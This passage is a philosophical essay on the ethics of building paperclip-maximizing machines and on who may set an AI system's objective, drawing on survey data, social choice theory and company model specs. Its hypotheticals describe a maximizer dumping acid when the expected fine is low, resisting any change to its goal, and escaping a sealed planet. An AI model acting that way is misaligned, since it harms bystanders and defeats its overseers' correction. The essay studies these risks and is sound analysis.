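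Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested how mentioning a robot's designers affects people's moral judgments. They recruited 1,002 US adults in August 2025 and gave each one version of a story in which a runaway train will hit a wall and kill the four miners aboard unless someone switches it to a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. One group read about a repairman at the switch, another about an advanced repair robot, and a third about the same robot with the added detail that the company's engineers programmed it. A fourth group also read about the programmed robot, but judged whether it was permissible for the engineers to program it to divert the train and whether they should.

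| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the plain robot about equally. Mentioning the engineers lowered approval, even though the robot did the same thing. The share of people who thought the robot should divert the train was 10.4 percentage points lower for the programmed robot than for the plain one (p = 0.008), and the share who thought the engineers should program it to do so was 13.4 points lower (p = 0.001). The effect on permissibility was weaker, with drops of 9.2 points for the programmed robot (p = 0.029) and 8.1 for the engineers (p = 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance).

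Chen and Xie conclude that people apply stricter moral rules once they see human design behind a machine. The comparison with the plain robot supports this, but the one with the repairman is less clear. The engineers' "should" figure was 7.8 points below the repairman's, with a p-value of 0.058. In every group, most people still favoured saving the four.

The experiment can't show why approval fell. People may dislike turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or they may object to giving a machine this kind of decision at all. When a language model sorted participants' written explanations, the second objection appeared in 7.6% of those about the plain robot and 12.4% of those about the programmed one. Chen and Xie treat this part of the study as exploratory. They also didn't tell participants whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on data, which might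 well affect how people judge the engineers.

A survey can't settle whether engineers *are* responsible, and the engineers in this one were trying to save lives, not make paperclips. It also provides limited evidence about (c), because participants had to choose between "permissible" and "impermissible", with no option to say that the question didn't apply. They could have said so in their explanations, but that isn't among the eight themes the model found there. People seem to find it natural to judge those who program a machine, and may judge them more strictly than the machine alone.

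### A maximizer in an ordinary economy

In every case so far, there have been people nearby whom the machine could hurt. If (c) arises only because of them, it should not arise when no one is nearby.

The first case is a maximizer of modest ability in an ordinary town. It can't take over anything, so it buys wire, sells some of its paperclips to pay for more, and competes with other factories. The wire merchant agrees to every sale, and customers get cheap paperclips, which counts in the machine's favour.

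People who aren't party to these deals have less protection. Suppose that dumping used acid in the river saves the factory $2,000, with a 10% chance of a $5,000 fine. The expected fine is $500, so the machine dumps the acid and spends the savings on wire. At the same rate of detection, a fine above $20,000 would stop it. The machine obeys a law only when it expects to lose money by breaking it, so the expected fine would have to be large enough in every case.

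Some human-run companies reason the same way. But a company has employees, and one of them may refuse to open the valve or call a newspaper. The machine has no employees unless somebody adds them. The moral question at this stage is whether a builder may release something whose good behaviour depends entirely on other people catching it. The answer may be yes where the law is good and the machine is weak.

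### A maximizer that stops at 200

Next, suppose the builder caps the output at 200 paperclips and uses only their own wire and electricity. A cap may not do what the builder expects, as with the machine that kept checking its count, but suppose this one works and nobody gets hurt.

Ana and Ben each build one of these machines. Ana tests hers for a month in a locked shed. Ben connects his to the internet on the first evening, with no idea whether the cap will hold. Both machines make 200 paperclips and stop. Anyone advising Ben that afternoon would have told him to wait, and that would have been good advice even though the cap held. Yet if only actual harm matters, Ben acted no worse than Ana.

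The remaining question is how much care a builder owes people who turn out to have been safe. Ana has a good answer, and most people would say she did nothing wrong.

### Sealed on a lifeless planet

An uncapped maximizer on a planet with no life, no visitors and no way for the machine to leave or send a signal would turn the whole planet into paperclips. This is the best case for the neutrality thesis, the view that tools are value neutral. Even Miller, who rejects the thesis, says that a gun floating in outer space is value neutral, because nobody is there to use it or to rank one outcome above another.

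Somebody might have wanted the planet later. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimates what humanity loses by being slow to settle space. The local supercluster of galaxies has about $10^{13}$ stars. If each could support ten billion people, that makes $10^{23}$ people at a time. With lives of a century, or about $3.2 \times 10^9$ seconds, each second of delay costs

$$\frac{10^{23}}{3.2 \times 10^9} \approx 3 \times 10^{13}$$

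possible lives, or about thirty trillion.

By this reasoning, a planet full of paperclips could mean that billions of people who might have lived there never exist. Whether this is a moral loss is a famous dispute in population ethics. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible will say it is. Others hold that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and that never existing is not bad for anyone.

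Even for a utilitarian, losing the planet is a smaller worry than the maximizer escaping. Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Similar arithmetic applies to the seal. The planet takes up one star's worth of room out of the supercluster's $10^{13}$. If an escaped maximizer would ruin the whole supercluster, the risk of escape outweighs the loss of the planet unless the chance of escape is below one in ten trillion, which no engineer could honestly promise.

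If the seal is perfect and nobody will ever want the planet, there is little left to object to. Some environmental philosophers would still object to the loss of its mountains and canyons. In 1973, Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth destroying every living thing he could before he died, and thought this would be wrong even though it harmed no other person. That view is harder to apply to a planet without life. The builder could also have spent the rocket money on hospitals, but the same objection applies to many expensive hobbies. Most people would probably let the builder go ahead.

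### If the machine can feel

The definition of a paperclip maximizer leaves open whether it has experiences. Yudkowsky described one without pleasure or pain, but a builder might not know whether theirs could feel either. If the machine can suffer, it may be a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Then even on an otherwise lifeless planet, the machine itself could be harmed.

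Two designs might produce exactly the same number of paperclips but differ in what the machine feels. One machine feels a little pleasure whenever it finishes a paperclip, while the other is in pain except at the moment it finishes one. A builder who cares only about paperclips has no reason to prefer either design and could choose by tossing a coin. It is very hard to believe that this would be all right, even with no human being within a billion kilometres of the machine.

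In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that people would owe more to such a machine than to a human stranger because they brought it into existence and shaped it, much as parents have special duties to their children. They also advise against making machines whose moral status is unclear, because doing so risks either treating a person as a thing or sacrificing human interests for a thing. This is sensible advice for a builder who only wants paperclips, since an ordinary press can make them. It is harder to follow in AI research, where researchers disagree about which systems might be conscious.

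Suppose the builder chooses the happier design, a machine that wants nothing but paperclips because somebody decided that it should. Petersen defended something like this in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), arguing that it can be permissible to design intelligent robots that want to serve human ends. The usual objection is that this would be slavery, but slaves have other things they want to do with their lives, and these robots would be doing what they most want. The builder also hasn't made anyone worse off, because a robot with different desires would have been a different robot. Petersen points out that few ethical theories can easily explain what would be wrong even with engineering humans eager to serve.

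In *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), Adam Bales argues that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. A defender of Petersen can ask whose autonomy the builder violates, since the machine doesn't exist when the builder chooses its desires. One possible answer is that the wrong lies in the machine's later life, which it lives entirely on someone else's terms. People don't choose their first desires either, but evolution didn't shape us to serve anyone's purposes, and we can question what we were brought up to want.

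In a second paper, *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Schwitzgebel and Garza turn that last point into a rule for designers. If a machine deserves the same moral consideration as a human, its makers should leave it free to explore values other than those they gave it. Schwitzgebel and Garza worry especially about machines that would cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their creators.

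No paperclip maximizer could meet this standard. It would study other values only if doing so led to more paperclips, and it would take itself apart for the metal if that raised the total. So if Schwitzgebel and Garza are right and the machine is conscious in the way people are, building it is wrong even where it can't hurt anyone else. Petersen's argument is a serious reason to doubt this, and the dispute is far from settled.

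The builder now has to justify the seal too. The machine wants every tonne of iron beyond the planet and can't have any of it, and no number of paperclips will ever be enough for it. If going without causes it distress, the builder has arranged for that distress to last as long as the machine does. Letting it out would be worse for everyone else. Switching it off might be kinder, but would kill a being that the builder chose to create.

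### Clips on a screen

The last machine is a ten-line program that draws a paperclip, adds one to a counter and repeats. It is a single-objective optimizer in a loose sense, though it can do only one thing. It has no model of the world and can't affect anything outside its window, and hardly anyone would think it has feelings.

Nobody needs to think about ethics before writing the ten-line program, and an ethics review would waste the reviewers' time. But as with the hobbyist's wire-bending program, that judgment depends on the details, including where the program runs. On the author's laptop, it uses a few pennies' worth of electricity. If the author left the same ten lines running on a hospital's server and they slowed down the patient records, the nurses would be right to complain.

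## Who may choose the objective

Someone who writes a ten-line program that draws paperclips on a laptop doesn't need anyone's permission to run it. A builder who connects a machine to a town's electricity supply might need permission, even if the machine's objective is a good one. Suppose the builder programs the machine to keep homes warm instead of making paperclips, and switches it on without telling anybody. The townspeople may like warm homes and still object that the builder had no right to decide for them, just as a patient can object to a successful operation they never agreed to.

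People with the authority to choose an objective can also choose a terrible one. A town council with full legal authority over the town's electricity could vote to use the whole winter's supply to make paperclips. Whether an objective is good and who has the authority to set it are separate questions, and a builder can get either wrong.

### A firm doesn't hold a vote on its products

The wants view is most convincing on the question of authority. A stationery firm that switches from staples to paperclips doesn't ask the public first, and hardly anyone thinks it should. If a firm may choose its products without a public vote, it seems that it may choose its machine's goal that way too.

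In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) give this argument some support. They point out that people who disagree about the best choice may still agree that firms should be free to design products and compete within the rules. Open societies value that freedom for its own sake. It even includes some harm to others, since a firm may ruin a rival by winning its customers without breaking any norm.

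In an essay on how to treat agents with different values, Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who like paperclips. They are kind, obey the law, and spend their own money on paperclips, which they keep in their garages. Carlsmith compares them to stamp collectors and people who listen to noise music. If a neighbour wants them to stop, Carlsmith calls that preference "meddling", because it concerns what other people do in a space that is properly theirs. Carlsmith thinks a liberal society should leave the sect alone.

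John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this attitude in *On Liberty* (1859). On his harm principle, society may use force against people only to prevent harm to others. The principle protects the sect and a hobbyist with one press and one roll of wire, but not a builder whose machine fills the flat next door with fumes. Mill also had to decide which losses count, and he held that a trader who loses customers in fair competition has no right to protection from that loss. So "my machine harms nobody" is a claim about what people are entitled to as well as about the machine's effects.

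Another common principle in writing on democracy is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Taken literally, it is too broad. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband greatly affects all four, but nobody thinks all five should vote on it.

A narrower version is easier to defend. People have a strong claim to a say when someone else's decision controls something they need and they have no practical way to avoid it. Customers who dislike the stationery firm can buy their paperclips elsewhere, but a family whose only electricity comes through the builder's machine has no such alternative, and their claim is stronger if nobody can reverse the decision later. The builder's best case therefore works for small machines and weakens as the machine becomes more powerful, because a firm's freedom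 to choose its products rests on the assumption that other people can refuse them.

### When one group's choice shapes the future

Carlsmith's sect then comes to hold more power than all other groups combined. Its members do this by being cleverer and better organised than everyone else, without cheating or hurting anybody. They still respect everyone's rights, and other people have ample room to live as they like, but most of the future's resources go into paperclips.

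Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different problem from a machine that kills people and takes their things. The situation resembles a race between two countries to settle empty land, and it doesn't justify the violence people may use against an invader. Others may compete with the sect, but they may not treat its members as enemies just for wanting something else.

A builder can appeal to this to defend liking paperclips, but not to defend making a paperclip maximizer. The sect earned tolerance because its members respect other people's boundaries even when that means fewer paperclips, which the maximizer wouldn't do.

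In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the writer C. S. Lewis argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is really some people's power over other people, including people not yet born. He imagined planners, whom he called the Conditioners, with enough science to give their descendants whatever values they chose. The descendants would seem to inherit great power, but they would be weaker than any generation before them, because the Conditioners would have decided what they wanted to do with it. The Conditioners themselves, having put aside all inherited values as mere material to work on, would have only their impulses of the moment to guide their choice.

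An obvious objection is that every generation shapes the next, and parents who teach their children honesty aren't tyrants. Lewis answered that traditional teachers pass on values they believe also bind them, as grown birds teach young ones to fly, while the Conditioners don't consider themselves bound by the values they instill. This answer relies on his belief in a moral law that people discover rather than invent.

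Building a powerful paperclip maximizer would impose the builder's passing wish for paperclips on people who never met the builder. Children can grow up and reject what their parents taught them, but the maximizer would resist any change to its goal. Even if it left people's values alone, it would determine what sort of world they had to live in, and they could not vote it out.

### Direct and social goals

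Korinek and Balwit call an AI system *directly* aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the person or organisation that creates and runs it. It is *socially* aligned if its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, counting everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a system to keep people using a social network for as long as possible. It works, but it also makes politics much more polarised. If that result dismays Mark, he gave the system too narrow a goal, and direct alignment has failed. If he learns of the polarisation and keeps running the system anyway, it is doing what he wants, and social alignment has failed.

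A paperclip maximizer that does exactly what its builder intended has perfect direct alignment. The engineering has already succeeded, so improving it won't help the builder's neighbours.

Social alignment would be easy to define if society had one complete ranking of all the options. But the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in 1785 that majority votes may not produce one. Suppose three residents rank the uses for a town's spare electricity like this:

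| Resident | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | Make paperclips | Heat the pool | Light the streets | Waste it |
| Nurse | Heat the pool | Light the streets | Make paperclips | Waste it |
| Teacher | Light the streets | Make paperclips | Heat the pool | Waste it |

Paperclips beat the pool, the pool beats the street lights, and the street lights beat paperclips, each by two votes to one, so no option beats both of the others. If the town votes on two options at a time and drops the loser, the result depends on the order. Starting with paperclips against the pool leads to street lights, while starting with the pool against the street lights leads to paperclips. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the objective without casting a vote.

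The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that when people rank three or more options, no method of combining their rankings can always give a consistent group ranking and meet a few mild-looking conditions, unless it follows one person's ranking.

Adding up everyone's welfare instead of counting votes also leaves a choice to make. Let $u_i$ be the welfare of household $i$. Korinek and Balwit describe two common ways to score an outcome:

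$$W_{\text{sum}} = \sum_i u_i \qquad\qquad W_{\text{worst-off}} = \min_i u_i$$

If one plan gives three households 9, 9 and 1, and another gives each of them 5, the first has the higher total (19 against 15) and the second is better for the worst-off household (5 against 1). A builder who promises to "maximize social welfare" still has to choose a formula, and in doing so decides whether the third household gets 1 or 5.

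Korinek and Balwit think a machine can be socially aligned even when people disagree, as long as it never acts against the rankings that society does agree on. All three residents put waste last, so a machine that wasted the electricity would go against the town's wishes whichever other use was best. Societies also agree widely on some important comparisons, such as that saving lives is better than not saving them. Where there is no agreement, the machine's operator may sometimes choose freely, but at other times the town needs a way to settle the conflict first. This standard is sensible, and a powerful paperclip maximizer would fail it.

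They also consider a builder who wants only what is best for everyone. If this builder knew society's preferences, they would solve the problem alone. But if the builder misjudges what people want, or people change their minds, the builder becomes a dictator, so there must still be some way to overrule even a well-meaning builder.

### Conflict among the people a system serves

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) borrows the economist's term "principal" for a person on whose behalf an agent acts. A system can go wrong because its objective is a poor stand-in for what a principal wants, because the principal can't see what the system is doing, or because the system has several principals who want different things. LaCroix separates "shareholders", who create, run, use or profit from a system, from "stakeholders", whom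 it affects. On this account, any claim that a system is aligned must specify for whom.

Fixing one problem may not fix the others. Even if the builder specified the paperclips down to the alloy and published all the code, the neighbours would still lose their electricity, though they would understand how. LaCroix thinks the worst conflicts arise when stakeholders are not also shareholders. Such stakeholders usually can't inspect the system or influence its objective, so they are badly placed to correct it.

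LaCroix also proposes a "scaling hypothesis", that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had a narrow target and few people with a direct stake in it. A general-purpose model has to serve users who disagree about what it should do. LaCroix presents the hypothesis as a structural claim, not a theorem, and it has exceptions. A paperclip maximizer's goal is narrower than AlphaFold's, but a powerful one would affect everyone. The number of people with a claim to a say in a machine's objective depends on what the machine can do to them, however short its objective function is.

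### Fair principles without moral agreement

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that finding the true moral theory would not settle what AI should do. Reasonable people disagree about morality, and someone who had found the true theory probably couldn't persuade everyone else of it. Building it into a powerful machine anyway would mean imposing it on the people who weren't persuaded. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people can accept as fair despite their disagreement, and considers three ways to find them.

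One way to choose the objective is to look for principles that people already share, though perhaps for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate, since there is support for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. The most widely accepted rights protect people from things such as violence, so they can rule out a machine that takes people apart for their atoms, but they don't determine what a builder should make instead. Published codes of AI ethics also seem to share principles like fairness and transparency, but a 2019 review of 84 such documents found much less agreement on what those words mean. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and regions including Africa and Central Asia had little part in them.

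Gabriel's second approach uses John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. In a town of 1,000 people that includes the builder, someone who didn't know which of them they were would be unlikely to agree to a machine that gives no weight to the 999 who aren't the builder. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would insist on safety, and he suggests more tentatively that they would want humans to keep some control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. The weakness of this approach is that the agreement is hypothetical, and the builder still hasn't asked anyone for consent.

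The third approach is to ask people, through votes and public discussion. Voting runs into Condorcet's problem, but Gabriel points out that it can show that people have endorsed a principle, which a good argument can't do even if it justifies the principle. That endorsement can make the principle binding on those who lost the vote. He allows that weak systems may not need this kind of legitimacy, though systems that make decisions for a whole country may well need it.

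LaCroix doubts that fair procedures are enough. People can agree on how to choose an objective and still end up with one that measures the wrong thing, or with a machine they can't check. In real institutions, some people also have more expertise and information than others, so they have more influence even over a procedure open to everyone. These are good reasons to add inspection and a right of appeal to a fair procedure, but not reasons for the builder to skip it.

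### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed taking the choice away from the builder. A very advanced machine would work out and act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Korinek and Balwit quote a definition of this as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and were more the people we wished to be. The volition is "extrapolated" because the machine predicts what people would want after such improvements, and "coherent" because the machine acts only where those improved wishes agree.

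Suppose the builder's team can give such a machine any goal. As Carlsmith describes the proposal, Yudkowsky thought the team should not install its own values, even improved versions of them. His reasons included fairness, not being a jerk, and acting as you would want others to act in your place. Under the proposal, the builder's love of paperclips would count as one person's wish among billions, and it might not remain after the extrapolation of people's values.

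The most common objection is that somebody still has to choose the procedure. People might come to want different things depending on what they learn first, whom they talk to, and how long they have to think. Somebody must also decide how much agreement is enough and what the machine does when there is too little.

Somebody must also decide whom to count. Yudkowsky's proposal counts humans. Carlsmith argues that if people already share the world with intelligent AI systems that are moral patients, those systems should plausibly be counted too. Excluding them because they aren't human looks like prejudice, and excluding them because they have different values is worse, since the same reasoning would exclude many humans and, in the end, everyone but the programmers.

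The choice of who counts can decide the result. If 60 residents want heating and 100 conscious machines want paperclips, heating wins by 60 to 0 if only humans count but loses by 100 to 60 if the machines count too. Including machines also lets their builder cheat by copying them until they form a majority. Carlsmith admits that the details get "gnarly fast", and he doesn't claim to have a plan.

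The objection shows that coherent extrapolated volition can't completely remove the builder's choice, but the proposal still makes a difference. Someone has to write the rules of an election too, and an election is still very different from a coup. A more serious problem is that predicting what people would want is not the same as getting their consent. If the machine predicts that wiser versions of the townspeople would have chosen paperclips, the townspeople can't check the prediction, and they may reasonably want to decide for themselves.

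### Doing what the operator wants

Many researchers set these problems aside and aim for a more modest goal. Christiano's definition of "intent alignment", which Korinek and Balwit quote, counts an AI as aligned with an operator if it is *trying* to do what the operator wants. The definition does not require the operator to want anything good.

There is a reasonable argument for working on intent alignment first. An operator with decent intentions could tell an intent-aligned machine to do what is ethically best. The machine would understand that the operator didn't mean "whatever I currently believe is best" and would take into account that the operator might be wrong. It could also help people with moral philosophy, so nobody would need to finish the subject beforehand. Unlike a paperclip maximizer, it would also stop pursuing a goal if its operator had second thoughts.

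The argument depends on the operator's intentions, and operators want different things. Suppose the builder tells one machine to get all 100 units of the town's electricity for the press, and the council tells another to get all 100 for the houses. Both machines are perfectly intent-aligned, but together they are trying to use 200 units when there are only 100. Intent alignment doesn't determine which machine should give way, so the stronger one will probably get the electricity. If engineers perfect intent alignment, the outcome will depend even more on who the operators are.

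Leaving ethics for later may also leave it too late, because an operator could order an intent-aligned machine to build a paperclip maximizer that nobody could then correct. Gabriel has another reason to doubt that people can solve the technical problem first and add whatever values they like afterwards. Reinforcement learning, a common training method, trains a system to get as much reward as possible over time. That suits moral theories on which people should produce as much good as possible, but it is harder to fit to rights, which forbid some acts however much good they would do. Engineers who postpone the moral questions may therefore already be favouring some answers through their choice of method.

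Korinek and Balwit suggest putting some rules on the machines as well as on their operators. Laws usually apply to a machine through the person who runs it, and that is enough if the operator obeys the law and the machine obeys the operator. If either disobeys, a rule that applies to the machine itself, such as never cutting off a hospital, gives people some further protection.

### Who decides now

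Companies write the rules for the most widely used AI systems. OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A builder could use an OpenAI model to sell as many paperclips as possible, but has no authority to remove the company's firmest limits. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that those limits come only from the Spec.

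Some of the changes directly affect people outside this chain. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI moved the principle about controlling side effects from the top level, where nobody but OpenAI could override it, to the user level, where users can. He regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. Other limits still apply, including those on serious harm. But the user who can now set the principle aside is also the one giving the orders, and the side effects mostly fall on other people.

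The revised Spec also contains a warning that applies to coherent extrapolated volition. OpenAI doesn't want a model to decide privately what a person "really" wants, or "what future society should choose". The model may point out that a user will probably regret an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. This protects users from a model that would replace their judgment with its own, and it also leaves more power with whoever is entitled to give the instructions.

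Writing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its released models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to put human oversight of AI ahead of its other values for now, and tells it to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic requests it. Anthropic has made a real attempt to limit its own authority, but it wrote the limit and can rewrite it.

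Both companies have tried asking the public. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "help shape". In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their answers with the Spec. It adopted some of the changes the answers suggested and rejected others.

Anthropic went further in 2023 by letting members of the public write most of the content of a small research model's rules. Working with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the most widely supported proposals into a constitution, which overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, and trained the model on it. But they decided whom to ask, how to merge similar proposals and how much support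 a rule needed. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of the Claude models it sold.

So members of the public could change some of the wording, and in one case a principle in a commercial product, when the company agreed. They could not make the company accept a rule it disliked, and neither exercise covered whether it should build the models at all. People who live beside a proposed factory often have more power than this. They can object before construction starts, and an independent planning authority can refuse permission. Korinek and Balwit propose a partly similar process for AI, in which a system's likely effects would be assessed and published, as governments require before they build a highway or an airport. An assessment can't stop a builder by itself, but people affected by the system would learn about it while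 they still had time to object.
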